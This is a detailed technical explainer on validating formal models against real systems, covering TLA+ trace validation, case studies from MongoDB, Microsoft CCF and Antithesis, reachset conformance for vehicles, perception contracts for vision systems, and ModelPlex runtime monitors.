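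The alternative is conformance testing: running the program and checking whether the model allows the program's behavior. These tests run the real compiled program, but they cover only the cases that someone tries.

Most of the studies below use models written in TLA+. A TLA+ model lists a system's variables, their possible starting values and the steps that may change them. A model checker called TLC explores every state the model can reach, provided someone first limits the model to a finite size.

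### Matching a log to the model

Trace validation checks a recorded run in four steps:

1. Engineers add statements to the program that log an event whenever it completes a step that matters to the model, such as sending a message.
2. They run the program and merge the logs from all its machines into one sequence, ordered by time.
3. Starting from the model's initial states, TLC follows only the steps that agree with the next log entry. If the log omits a variable, TLC tries every value that the model allows.
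4. The log passes if at least one run of the model agrees with all of it.

Suppose a server manages a lock that only one client may hold at a time. The model records who holds the lock and who is waiting. A client may request the lock at any time, the server may grant a free lock to any waiting client, and only the holder may release it. The program logs who requests and who releases, but not who receives a grant.

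| Log entry | Model states that fit |
|---|---|
| 1. A requests | Lock free; A waiting |
| 2. B requests | Lock free; A and B waiting |
| 3. Server grants | A holds, B waiting; or B holds, A waiting |
| 4. A releases | Lock free; B waiting |
| 5. Server grants | B holds |

After the third entry TLC has two candidates. The fourth eliminates the one in which B holds the lock, and the log passes.

Now suppose the server has a bug and frees the lock whenever any client sends a release message. A and B request the lock, and the server grants it to A. B gives up waiting and sends a release message, which a correct server would ignore. The faulty server frees the lock and grants it to B, so both clients hold it.

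If the log includes the recipient of each grant, it has five entries: A requests, B requests, A receives, B releases, B receives. After the third entry, the only possible state is that A holds the lock, and the model has no step from there in which B releases it, so the log fails the check. TLC can't display a faulty run of the model, because no run matches the log, but it can show the longest partial match. Here that match covers the first three entries, so the engineer should look at the fourth.

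If the log doesn't name the recipients, the same faulty run passes. TLC fills in B as the recipient of the first grant, has B release the lock, and fills in A as the recipient of the second. This sequence matches every log entry, but it isn't what happened.

*Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) counts a log as passing if the model allows at least one run that fits it. A complete log fits only one run, so passing means that the model allows the actual run. With an incomplete log, passing means only that the model allows some run that would have left the same log.

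A failure shows that the model and program don't match, but not which one is wrong. In one of Cirstea and colleagues' case studies, a program let a machine send itself a message, which the model ruled out for no good reason. A misplaced log statement can also cause a failure.

### How much to log

Incomplete logs also make the search slower. Cirstea and colleagues measured this on two-phase commit, a protocol in which a manager may complete a transaction only after every participant has reported that it is ready. For a run with 16 participants and 90 log entries, TLC explored 91 states when the log was complete. When the log contained only event names, TLC explored about 557,000 states, even with depth-first search, which follows one candidate as far as possible before trying another. TLC's usual method, which advances all candidates together, hadn't finished after an hour.

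Engineers rarely need to log everything. For a data store with 12 clients, logging event names and arguments was enough, because they determined the values of all the variables. TLC then explored 310 states to check 308 log entries.

Even a sparse log can expose a serious bug. A programmer might write the two-phase commit manager so that it counts "ready" messages without recording who sent them. If a participant gets no reply and resends its message, the manager counts it twice and may complete the transaction before all participants are ready. TLC found this bug in under a minute with 16 participants, using a log containing only event names.

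### Two experiments at MongoDB

MongoDB makes a database that usually keeps copies of its data on three servers. The servers agree on the order of changes using a protocol similar to Raft, which many other systems use. They elect a leader, which adds each change to its log and sends it to the followers. A change is committed once a majority of the servers have it.

In 2020 two of the company's engineers tried to validate traces of this database, and one of them later described the attempt in *Conformance Checking at MongoDB* (Davis, 2025). They chose an existing TLA+ model of how servers learn which changes are committed. They collected traces from about 300 handwritten tests and from a fuzzer that cut and restored network connections at random.

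No trace from the program ever matched the model. In the model, an old leader steps down at the same instant as a new one takes over, but in the program the old leader steps down first. The engineers had known about this simplification and tried to hide it with a script that adjusted the traces, but the script didn't work. They had also spent a month finding out how to record a consistent snapshot of a multithreaded program. They stopped after ten weeks, partly because they would have had to start almost from scratch for the next model. They could have logged fewer variables, but feared that too many faulty runs would then pass.

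Their colleague Max Hirschhorn worked in the opposite direction, from the model to the program. MongoDB's product for mobile devices let several people edit the same data offline and then merged their changes. The phones ran C++ and the server had just been rewritten in Go, and both had to merge changes identically. Hirschhorn spent two weeks translating the 21 merging rules, about 1,000 lines of C++, into TLA+. TLC crashed when one person swapped two elements of an array while another moved one. The rules recursed infinitely in that case, and the C++ code had the same bug.

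Hirschhorn then limited the model to three participants, each making one change to an array of three elements. This model has 4,913 possible runs, and he generated a C++ test from each. Together the tests exercised every branch of the code. Handwritten tests had reached 21% of the branches, and millions of runs under a fuzzer had reached 92%.

Later papers, including one by Cirstea and colleagues, credit MongoDB's trace-validation experiment with finding a bug. According to Davis, that experiment found no bugs, and the recursion bug was found in the test-generation experiment, before any generated test had run.

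The outcomes probably differed more because of the models than because of the direction of testing. Hirschhorn had transcribed his model from the code, while the database model was written long after most of the program and was much more abstract. *Yet more code conformance checking*, a post by a developer of smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), supports this explanation. The developer took MongoDB's paper as advice against trace validation but tried it anyway, because the team had built its models from the code. The team now checks the traces at the end of each test.

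### Six bugs at Microsoft

Much like MongoDB, the CCF team started with a large C++ program and a model that didn't quite match it. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) describes how they brought the two into agreement. CCF uses a heavily modified version of Raft that nobody had proved correct. The team's model of it has 13 variables and 17 kinds of step.

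They added 15 log statements and ran the servers under a test driver that gave them all the same clock and could delay, reorder or drop messages. This took about a day. Getting most of the traces to match took about two engineer-months, much of it spent working out whether the model or the program was wrong. Where the program did two of the model's steps at once, they allowed both in a single step of the trace. The program didn't log lost messages, so they had TLC allow for a loss before any step.

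One of the bugs shows that the method can find problems that don't appear in the traces. For each follower, a CCF leader keeps a number that records how much of the follower's log is known to match its own. When a follower rejected new entries, the model left this number unchanged, but the traces showed that the program could lower it. The team changed one line of the model to match the program, then ran random simulations, which found a run of 34 states that violated one of the main safety properties. A test of the real program based on this run confirmed that a leader could wrongly treat changes as committed.

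Checking the original model could not have found this bug, because the model didn't contain the faulty behaviour. Once the model had been corrected to match the traces, TLC could search it for consequences that no test had reached.

The existing tests had already triggered another bug, which let a follower discard committed entries. The tests still passed because their assertions didn't check for this. Trace validation exposed the bug by comparing every logged state with the model.

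Howard and colleagues list six serious bugs in the protocol, five that could violate safety and one that could leave the system permanently stuck. Trace validation didn't find all of them. The team found one through 48 hours of model checking on a 128-core machine, and another by reading the code while aligning it with the model. They fixed all six before any users were affected, partly by luck. One bug could have produced two leaders at once, but only if operators replaced several servers together, and they had always changed them one at a time.

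The combination is worthwhile because model checking covered far more states than testing did. The team's model checking covered about 100 million states, at roughly a million a minute, while tests of the complete system covered about 10,000, at roughly a thousand a minute. However, the 100 million states are evidence about the program only to the extent that the traces have shown the model to be accurate.

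### Injecting faults into Raft

Testing on a healthy network reveals little about a protocol designed to survive failures. Antithesis sells a service that runs a whole distributed system in a simulator, with random inputs and deliberate faults. Three of its staff, TW Lim, Marco Primi and Rohan Padhye (2026), used it on several implementations of Raft and found bugs in every one. In their test, three servers each kept a running hash (a short fingerprint) of the commands they had applied, and the hashes had to match after the same number of commands. Network faults were enough to make them differ.

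The most serious bug in HashiCorp's Raft library came from an optimisation. Raft's proof assumes that a server finishes handling one message before it starts the next. The library handles most messages this way, but it processes heartbeats, which a leader sends to show that it is still active, on a separate thread.

Raft calls each period of leadership a term and numbers the terms. Suppose server A leads term 7 and is about to label a new entry with its current term when a heartbeat arrives from server B, the leader of term 8. Another thread on A changes A's current term to 8, and A labels the entry with 8 before it detects that it is no longer the leader. Other servers can't distinguish this entry from one that B created, so some apply A's command and others apply B's.

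*Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) reports that such gaps are common. ZooKeeper, a widely used coordination service, carries out a single step of its protocol as several concurrent operations, and a model with only the single step can't reveal bugs that depend on the order of those operations. Engineers can therefore merge steps to make a trace match only if nothing relevant can happen between them. Otherwise, as in HashiCorp's library, the model needs the smaller steps.

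In November 2026 Antithesis proved properties of two Raft libraries, HashiCorp's and the one from etcd, a widely used data store. The language model Claude Fable 5.2 wrote TLA+ models from the code, while people decided which features to include and reviewed the safety properties. The team then alternated between model checking, trace validation under injected faults, and proof attempts. Each exposed bugs in the code or omissions in the models. The team repaired both until the proofs succeeded and every test run conformed to the models.

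The proofs establish, among other things, that no term has two leaders and that no two servers apply different commands at the same position. Unlike CCF's model checking, they cover runs of any length. But they apply to the repaired designs, so someone using an unpatched library can't rely on them. The HashiCorp model also leaves out changes to the set of servers, where CCF had some of its bugs. The evidence that the code matches the models still comes from the test runs.

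### Comparing outputs on random inputs

Some models are programs that turn an input into an output, so checking code against them doesn't require a search. In differential testing, the engineer runs the model and the program on the same random inputs and looks for differences in their outputs. Tolmach and Klaus recommend this for translated models as a check that takes little effort.

Amazon uses this method to develop Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Cedar's developers prove theorems about a model written in Lean, and Cedar has a separate, faster implementation in Rust. A request should succeed only if some rule permits it and no rule forbids it.

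Suppose a programmer made the Rust version stop at the first rule that matches. If a matching "permit" comes before a matching "forbid", the program allows the request and the model denies it. No proof about the model could reveal this bug, because the model doesn't have it. Now suppose the designers let "permit" override "forbid" in both the program and the model. Their outputs always agree, so differential testing finds nothing, but trying to prove that any request matching a "forbid" is denied would expose the mistake.

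Random tests are more useful when the generator picks from a small set of users and files, because rules then match more often. Suppose each rule names one user and one file, and the generator picks from 1,000 of each. A given rule then matches one request in a million. In almost every test no rule matches and both versions deny the request, so their agreement is weak evidence that the code matches the model. With three users and three files, a given rule matches one request in nine, and a given "permit" and "forbid" both match one in 81. The first-match bug would then show up within minutes.

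Differential testing can also compare two verification tools. *Who checks the model checkers?* (Konnov, 2026) describes a fuzzer that generates TLA+ models and compares the results from two model checkers, TLC and Apalache. Developers were still finding non-trivial bugs in both tools in early 2026. A bug in TLC could make trace validation accept a faulty run. The same risk applies to several new AI-written alternatives to TLC, which have had far less use.

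### Models written by language models

If a language model writes the formal model, a conformance test is often the only evidence that the formal model describes the right program. *SysMoBench* (2025) benchmarks AI systems on writing formal models of real computing systems. Tolmach and Klaus report that leading language models scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on conformance to the code.

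When the SysMoBench team asked Claude for a TLA+ model of etcd's version of Raft, it returned essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper. That model passed every check but bore little resemblance to etcd's code. Model checking can't detect this substitution, because the textbook protocol is safe. For HashiCorp's library, the textbook model would have left out the heartbeat thread and therefore missed the worst bug.

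A subtler error appeared in a model of ZooKeeper. The real program keeps only the latest vote from each server, but the model kept the old ones as well. A trace that logs the recorded votes would fail when a server changed its vote, but one that logs only the messages might pass.

The models that Antithesis used were also AI-written and also had gaps, but the team kept comparing them with traces and correcting them. An AI-written model is a reasonable starting point if it is checked and corrected in this way.

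### Coverage and changing code

A single log entry showing that the car accelerated at 20 m/s with 30 m to go would show that the code does not follow the model. But the code can match the model on many runs and still contain a bug that appears only at particular values, such as the overflow in the car's 16-bit program, which never occurs in town traffic. Engineers should therefore choose runs that include every kind of step in the model, values near the limits of each data type, and the faults that the system is supposed to survive.

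Choosing tests well is difficult. The CCF team abandoned a fuzzer because it didn't produce enough interesting behaviour. When they simulated their model, they had to make failures less likely so that the simulated system would get further. Common coverage measures can also be misleading. MongoDB's generated tests reached every branch, but none had one participant make two changes in a row. A count of runs without a mismatch can support a statistical bound on failures, but only for conditions like those of the tests, and a simulator full of injected faults isn't much like normal operation.

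The program under test may also differ from the one in use. CCF's developers leave the log statements out of the version they ship, so their traces come from a slightly different binary. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, instead checks the behaviour of its production systems against TLA+ models. Couvrat (2026) reports in *How we continuously validate formal specifications in production* that this exposed a subtle bug that conventional testing had missed.

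Even an accurate model goes out of date as the program changes. CCF's developers now run trace validation in the automatic checks on their code. They had good reason to, since their first fix for one of the six bugs passed every test but was unsafe. They discovered this months later, when work on trace validation led them to make the model more precise.

etcd shows what can happen otherwise. In 2024 Cirstea and colleagues named it as one of the projects that had adopted trace validation. By November 2026, Antithesis found that the TLA+ model in etcd's repository no longer matched the code. A proof about that model would still be valid, but for a version of the program that people have stopped developing. The simplest protection is to treat a trace that doesn't match like any other failed test, and to accept no change until someone has corrected either the code or the model.

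## Widening the environment model to cover reality

Proofs and tests of the program don't check the most doubtful assumption about the car, that full braking gives 6 m/s². No single number is right for every road, tyre and load, so an engineer can put a range into the model and prove the car safe for every value in it. The model should over-approximate the car, which means it should allow everything the car can do on the road. This is the same relation as refinement, with the physical car in place of the program, but nobody can prove that it holds, because the car isn't a formal object.

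### Braking anywhere between 4 and 8 m/s²

Suppose that in the new model, the deceleration during full braking always lies between 4 and 8 m/s². It may change during a stop, for instance when the car crosses a wet patch. Control engineers describe this as a fixed value plus a bounded disturbance, here 6 m/s² plus or minus at most 2 m/s².

The old proof needs only small changes. The property that every period must preserve becomes d ≥ v²/8, which means the car can stop even if the brakes deliver only 4 m/s² throughout. While a car brakes at rate b over a short distance s, v² falls by 2bs. Because b is at least 4, v²/8 falls by at least s. Since d falls by exactly s, the property still holds however b varies. The condition for accelerating is the earlier formula with B = 4, so at 20 m/s the car needs 53.0 m instead of 36.0 m.

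The stronger claim requires the extra 17 m, so the car has to drive more slowly. At 36.0 m from the obstacle, the controller may now accelerate only if the car's speed is below about 16.4 m/s (59 km/h), whereas before it could accelerate even when the car was travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h).

The upper end of the braking range doesn't affect this result, but it would matter for a lorry following close behind, which is in danger when the car brakes hard. From 20 m/s, the car in the model can stop anywhere between 25 and 50 m further on.

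Engineers can treat other quantities the same way, such as the error of the distance sensor or the length of the control period. But too wide a range can produce false alarms, as with the inputs of the Arduino programs.

### Fitting the range to measurements

A wider range makes the model more likely to cover the real car but harder to prove safe. In *Reachset Conformance Testing of Hybrid Automata*, Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues (2016) formally defined this coverage as reachset conformance. The reachable set at time t contains every output, such as a position, possible at that time. A system conforms to a model if, for every input and at every time, its reachable set lies inside the model's.

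Roehm, Rausch and Althoff (2022), in *Reachset Conformance and Automatic Model Adaptation for Hybrid Systems*, prove that safety results carry over from model to system exactly when the system is reachset conformant to the model. If the system conforms and the model never enters an unsafe region, the system can't enter it either. If the system doesn't conform, then at some time it can reach an output that the model can't reach at that time. A safety requirement that forbids only that output at that time holds for the model but not for the system.

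Conformance carries over few properties besides safety from the model to the system. In an example from the 2016 paper, a system's output swings between −0.5 and 0.5, while the model's output starts anywhere between −1 and 1 and stays constant. The system conforms to the model, so the result that the output never exceeds 1 applies to it. But the system does not share the model's property that the output never changes.

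To test conformance, engineers record runs of the real system, calculate the model's reachable set for the same inputs, and look for measurements outside it. A single measurement outside the set refutes the model, but finding none does not prove that the system conforms. If engineers find one, they can enlarge the model's disturbance until the reachable set includes it. *Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023* (Althoff, 2023) presents a tool that checks conformance.

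Roehm and colleagues did this with an automated Volkswagen Passat. The car followed planned paths at 10 m/s through a single lane change, two kinds of double lane change and a slalom, five times each, for a total of about 3 km. Their model combined standard equations for a steered car with the car's own tracking controller, and added unknown disturbances to the forward motion, sideways motion and turning. An optimiser then searched for the bounds on these three disturbances that gave the smallest reachable sets still containing the measurements. The sets were at most 0.22 m wide and 0.47 m long. The researchers considered this narrow enough for their driving tasks, since a sideways uncertainty of more than 0.5 m could put the car in the next lane.

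They also advised collecting more data before relying on such a model. All 20 runs were at the same speed, and the equations treat road grip as constant, so the bounds can't be assumed to hold on a wet motorway.

Two details of the method can make a fitted bound too narrow. The test counts a measurement as a violation only if every position within the sensor's error lies outside the reachable set. That rule suits refuting a model, but an engineer relying on the model should require every such position to lie inside. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) points out that the later proof must also calculate reachable sets with at least as much slack as the fitting did. Otherwise a measurement may have fitted only because of slack that the proof leaves out.

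Having too few runs is a bigger problem. Suppose an engineer makes 20 test stops and takes the weakest as the lower end of the range. If the next stop happens under the same conditions, each of the 21 stops is equally likely to be the weakest, so the new one has a 1/21 chance, or about 5%, of falling below the range.

In *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) extend this to models with several bounds. If they fit k bounds to n independent runs, the probability that a new run falls outside the model is at most k/(n + 1), averaged over many possible series of tests. A guarantee for one particular series needs more runs. They tried the method on a KUKA industrial robot, fitting 7 bounds to 200 short recordings. The limit on the average probability was 3.5%, and about 2% of new recordings fell outside the model. But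 the new recordings came from the same 34 movements as the old ones, and the guarantee doesn't apply once operating conditions change.

### Keeping a simple model and bounding the distance to it

Sometimes it is easier to keep the model exact and bound how far the real system differs from it. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, argued that requiring identical outputs is too restrictive for systems that interact with the physical world. They instead let the relation R in a forward simulation link a system state to a model state whose output differs by up to a distance δ. Forward simulation otherwise works as before.

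Suppose that in the model of a lane-keeping controller, the car's distance from the centre of the lane halves at every step. Wind and bumps also push the real car up to 0.1 m either way per step. Let R link any two positions that differ by at most 0.2 m. In one step, the halving reduces the difference to at most 0.1 m, and wind and bumps add at most 0.1 m, so the difference is again at most 0.2 m. The real car therefore never strays more than δ = 0.2 m from the car in the model.

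To use this in a safety proof, the engineer enlarges the unsafe set by δ. If δ is 0.2 m and the car must stay within 0.9 m of the centre, the engineer proves that the model stays within 0.7 m. If the real car were ever more than 0.9 m away, the model would be more than 0.7 m away at the same moment, which the proof rules out.

The method suits lane keeping because the controller keeps correcting the error, but nothing corrects weak brakes. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 6 travels an extra v²/8 − v²/12 = v²/24 before it stops, which is 16.7 m at 20 m/s and 37.5 m at 30 m/s. A range of decelerations works better for the brakes, because a single δ for all speeds up to 30 m/s would require 37.5 m of extra room even at walking pace.

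### When the sensor is a camera

Both methods need a model to start from, but nobody can write an equation that turns a car's position, the weather and the light into a camera image. Researchers therefore model the error of the vision component instead of the images it receives.

A perception contract is a model that gives, for each true state, a set of estimates that the vision component may return. For example, if the car is 0.3 m left of the centre, the estimate might have to lie between 0.1 and 0.5 m left. The real component's estimates must always lie in the set, and the rest of the system must be safe whichever estimates from the set it receives.

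Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, start from the second requirement. They use labelled images to find the typical estimate for each state, then calculate the largest set around it for which the controller stays safe. The safety proof succeeds by construction, so they only have to measure how often real estimates fall inside the sets. In simulations of a lane-keeping car and a robot that drives along rows of maize, more than 90% of estimates fell inside the sets in parts of the state space. The fit was poor in some very safe states, such as a car in the middle of its lane pointing straight ahead.

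Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, start from the data. Their main case is a simulated aircraft that lands by camera and has to stay inside a corridor that narrows towards the runway. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Collect estimates under a range of lighting conditions, and fit a contract that contains about 91% of them.
2. Calculate every position the aircraft could reach if each estimate could be anywhere in the contract.
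3. If some of these positions lie outside the corridor, drop the lighting conditions with the largest errors, divide the starting positions into smaller groups, and repeat.

After 12 rounds, the algorithm had a contract that kept the aircraft in the corridor and contained 92.4% of the estimates. In simulation, all 30 landings in the remaining lighting conditions stayed in the corridor, while 8 of 10 landings in the discarded conditions left it. One discarded region combined nearly normal daylight with a sun angle at which glare hid the runway's features from the network. For a different set of starting positions, the algorithm correctly reported a counterexample instead of a proof, since all 30 simulated landings from those positions failed.

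The theorem, however, covers a landing only if every estimate lies in the contract. In the 30 safe landings, about 410 of 30,000 estimates did not, or about 14 per landing. The aircraft landed safely anyway, perhaps because later estimates made up for the occasional bad one. The proof helped identify which lighting conditions to trust, but the evidence that landings in those conditions are safe comes largely from the simulations. Results were similar for a racing drone, whose contract contained only 72.4% of the estimates. All 20 simulated flights in the approved conditions were safe, while 19 of 20 in other conditions were unsafe.

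*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses contracts at runtime. From each estimate, the software works out which true states the contract allows, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them. This gives some protection against perception errors that stay within the contract, but researchers have checked the contract only on samples.

### An aircraft on a taxiway

A contract treats all permitted errors alike, so the proof must hold for the worst possible sequence of them. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) instead counted how often each error occurs. They studied an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. Its neural network estimates the aircraft's heading and distance from the centre line.

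The researchers divided the aircraft's positions into five bands and its headings into three, and used 11,108 images to count how often the network confused one with another. Of the 7,035 images in which the aircraft was heading straight, the network classified 67.5% correctly, 30.4% as heading left and 2.1% as heading right. These frequencies replace the camera and the network in the model. A program then adds up the probabilities of all the runs in which the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35° away from it.

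The published figures let us trace one such run by hand. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. The network outputs the correct position (84.2%) but a left heading (30.4%), so the controller turns right. The aircraft is now right of the line and heading right. If the network then outputs a position on the line (33.9%) and a left heading (10.7%), the controller turns right again and the aircraft's heading exceeds 35°. Multiplying the four probabilities gives this run a probability of about 0.9%.

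Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a check on the network's internal values. The check rejects 17.9% of the images, and the system takes another picture after each rejection. On the images that pass, the network's accuracy is 65.8% for position and 76% for heading, compared with 62.4% and 70.0% on all images. With the check, the probability of the run above falls by more than half, to about 0.4%.

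Multiplying the probabilities in this way assumes that errors at successive moments are independent, but successive pictures show the same taxiway in the same light. A shadow that causes the first error could also cause the second, so the true probability may be much higher. The check has the same weakness. In the model, ten rejections in a row have a probability of about 3 in 100 million, but a dirty lens could cause all ten. The analysis also assumes that the 11,108 images represent the conditions in which the aircraft will operate, and that those conditions don't change.

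### Missing effects and margins that are too wide

A range of parameter values cannot represent an effect that the model leaves out, such as a braking delay. Suppose the car's real brakes do nothing for 0.3 s after the controller's command and then deliver 6 m/s². From 20 m/s, the car travels 6 m before the brakes act and 33.3 m afterwards. Its average deceleration over the total distance is 5.1 m/s², which is within the model's range of 4 to 8 m/s². From 5 m/s, the car travels 1.5 m before the brakes act and 2.1 m afterwards, so the average is only 3.5 m/s². The car needs 3.6 m to stop, but the proof allows only 3.1 m. Test stops at 20 m/s would seem to support the proof, even though its guarantee fails at 5 m/s.

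Widening the deceleration range doesn't solve this. Deceleration is zero during the delay, so the range would have to start at zero, and the model would then allow a car that never slows down, for which no distance is safe. Modeling the delay itself adds only about 6 m to the safe distance at 20 m/s.

Comparing complete traces instead of averages would have exposed the delay, because the speed stays constant for the first 0.3 s. But traces record only what happens during the tests, so if the obstacle stood still in every test, they won't show that a pedestrian can walk towards the car.

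Engineers can also make the range so wide that the car is hardly usable. If they lower the minimum braking to 1 m/s² to include ice, the car needs 206 m before it may accelerate at 20 m/s. With 50 m of free road ahead, it could not accelerate above about 9.7 m/s (35 km/h), even on a dry summer day. It is usually better to have several models, each with its own proof, for example one with braking from 4 to 8 m/s² for ordinary roads and one from 1 to 4 m/s² for ice. The car then has to detect which one applies, just as the landing aircraft has to detect whether the light is within the range its proof covers.

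## Monitoring assumptions in operation and falling back safely

Nobody can show before a journey that the brakes will always perform as the proof assumes, but the car can check during the journey whether they do. The component that checks is called a monitor. If it raises an alarm, a simpler, trusted action called the fallback takes over. For the car, this is full braking.

### Checking the model instead of the property

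Monitoring only the safety property itself doesn't work for physical systems, because nobody can turn back time and try something else after a violation, as Mitsch and Platzer (2018) point out in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*. For example, an alarm that sounds when a car reaches an obstacle comes too late to prevent the collision. Monitoring the property may be enough in ordinary software, where a program can often stop when a check fails and handle the error.

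It is better to monitor whether the car still moves as the model predicts than to monitor d ≥ v²/(2B), the property that every control period preserves. This property means that the car can still stop, so once it is false, the proof no longer gives any reason to expect that braking will stop the car in time.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and starts to brake 45 m from the obstacle. The proof assumes a deceleration of 6 m/s², but the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s². The table compares three monitors that take exact measurements every 0.1 s.

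| What the monitor checks | When the alarm sounds | Distance left | Deceleration needed from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car has not reached the obstacle | 3.4 s after braking starts | None | Too late |
| d ≥ v²/12 | After 2.3 s | About 10 m | About 6 m/s² |
| Each period of braking cuts the speed by 0.6 m/s | After 0.1 s | 43 m | 4.5 m/s² |

The last monitor can detect weak braking without identifying the cause, because rain, worn pads and a downhill slope would all show up as a smaller drop in speed.

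### Deriving a monitor from the proof

ModelPlex is a method for deriving monitors of this last kind from a verified model. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer first published it in 2014, and Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, automated much of it. Their main example is a water tank whose level x must stay between 0 and m. A controller chooses the flow f into the tank and makes a new choice at least every ε seconds. The model allows any flow from −1, which drains the tank, up to (m − x)/ε, which can't overfill it before the next choice. The derivation has four steps:

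1. Write down the question that the monitor has to answer. Let x be the level at the previous measurement and x⁺ the level now, and similarly for the flow f and the time t since the last choice. The formula ⟨model⟩(x = x⁺ and f = f⁺ and t = t⁺) is true if at least one run of the model leads from the old values to the new ones. The angle brackets mean "some run", whereas the square brackets in the safety theorem mean "every run".
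2. Replace "any number of rounds" with a single round, because the monitor will repeat the check in every round.
3. Use proof rules to remove the program from the formula piece by piece. A test in the program becomes a condition, a choice between two actions becomes an "or", and a differential equation gives way to its solution.
4. Keep the conditions that the prover can't settle in advance. They contain only arithmetic on measured values.

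For the tank, these conditions are

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε.

In each control cycle, a computer checks these conditions against the latest measurements and switches to the fallback if any is false. The prover also produces a proof that the conditions imply the formula in step 1. The proof matters because mistakes are easy to make when deriving a monitor by hand. For example, the tank model resets its clock to zero at the start of each round, so a hurried reader might add the condition t⁺ = 0 and forget that the clock runs after the reset.

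This formula is a model monitor, which compares two successive measurements. ModelPlex can also derive a controller monitor, which checks each decision before it reaches the valves, and a prediction monitor, which checks whether a deviation of limited size could make the system unsafe before the next cycle.

Mitsch and Platzer simulated a tank with a maximum level of 1 and a control cycle of 2 s. At 4 s the controller chose too large an inflow, and the controller monitor replaced the decision before it took effect. Between 12 and 14 s, an extra inflow of 0.05 per second entered the tank. The controller monitor could not detect this because the controller's decisions were all permitted. The model monitor detected it at the next measurement, and because the disturbance was small, the fallback kept the tank from overflowing.

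They also derived controller monitors for earlier case studies. The monitor for an adaptive cruise control has 78 arithmetic and logical operations and took 3.3 s to derive, and one for a ground robot has 108 and took 23.4 s. Formulas of this size are quick to evaluate in every cycle. Model monitors were harder to derive. For a car that obeys variable speed limits, an older version of the software produced one with 19,850 operations, and a person had to guide much of the derivation. These figures show that the method is practical for controllers, but they don't measure how well the monitors detect faults on real vehicles.

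### What a silent monitor proves

By the central theorem, the latest measured state is safe if the model is provably safe, the first measured state satisfies the starting condition, and every pair of successive measured states passes the model monitor.

Each passing check means the model has a run from one measured state to the next. Together, these runs form a single run from the first state to the latest. Every run of the model is safe, so the latest state is safe too.

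This gives a guarantee about one particular journey, which neither the original proof nor a test can provide. If the monitor has raised no alarm, the car has been safe at every measurement so far, however often brakes fail in general. The guarantee doesn't cover the next period, when the car may reach a wet patch.

The theorem also has conditions of its own:

- The starting condition must hold when the controller takes over.
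- The measurements must be correct.
- The monitor must include every quantity that the model changes or that the safety property mentions.
- The theorem covers only the moments of measurement. To say anything about the time in between, engineers need a limit on how far the system can stray from its model within one period.

The computer must also evaluate the formula correctly despite rounding. Mitsch and Platzer use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. Rounding may then cause false alarms, but it can't cause the monitor to miss a violation.

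### An alarm that comes too late for the car

The car from the braking proof is travelling at 20 m/s and is 36.0 m from the obstacle, the shortest distance at which its rule allows it to accelerate. It accelerates for one period, reaching 20.2 m/s with 34.0 m left, and then brakes. After 0.1 s of braking, its speed should have fallen by 0.6 m/s, but on the wet road it has fallen by only 0.4 m/s, to 19.8 m/s, so the monitor raises the alarm at the first opportunity.

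By then the car has 32.0 m left, but braking at 4 m/s² from 19.8 m/s, it needs 19.8²/8 = 49.0 m to stop. The fallback is full braking, which the car is already doing, so it hits the obstacle at 11.7 m/s, the same speed as without a monitor.

Mitsch and Platzer prove two theorems about recovery that help explain this. The first shows that a bad control decision is always recoverable, because the controller monitor can replace it before it has any physical effect. When the physics departs from the model, the second guarantees recovery only if the fallback acts from the start of the deviation and the system then follows the model. But a monitor can detect a deviation only after it has begun, so the fallback starts too late to meet the first condition. The second condition fails if the cause of the deviation, such as a wet road, persists after the alarm.

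To be safe, the car must be able to stop before the obstacle from wherever it is when the alarm sounds, with the brakes it actually has. Let b be the weakest deceleration those brakes might deliver. How far away must the obstacle be when the car starts to accelerate?

The car accelerates for one period, which takes e·v + A·e²/2 of distance and brings it to speed u = v + A·e. It then brakes for one period before the alarm, which takes u·e − b·e²/2 and leaves it at speed u − b·e. From there it needs (u − b·e)²/(2b) to stop. In total it needs

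d ≥ e·v + A·e²/2 + (u·e − b·e²/2) + (u − b·e)²/(2b).

Expanding the last term gives u²/(2b) − u·e + b·e²/2, which cancels the bracket before it. This leaves

d ≥ e·v + A·e²/2 + (v + A·e)²/(2b).

This is the original rule with b in place of B. For b = 4 m/s², it requires 53.0 m, the same distance as the wider model. So the monitor saves no distance if the fallback is the brake that has just proved weak.

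In general, the fallback must be safe under the worse model whenever the alarm can first sound, not only under the model that has just failed. ModelPlex's prediction monitor doesn't remove this requirement, because its theorem allows only for a deviation lasting one period. At 20 m/s, braking at 4 m/s² instead of 6 for one period uses up 0.66 m of the car's margin, so a car with 0.66 m to spare passes the check. But the weaker braking continues for the whole stop, which adds 16.7 m to the stopping distance.

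A monitor helps if the fallback is stronger than the part that failed. If the car has a second braking system, and the two together can slow it at 6.2 m/s², it can still stop from 19.8 m/s in 32.0 m. This works if the main brake leaks but not if the road is wet, since both systems depend on the same tyres.

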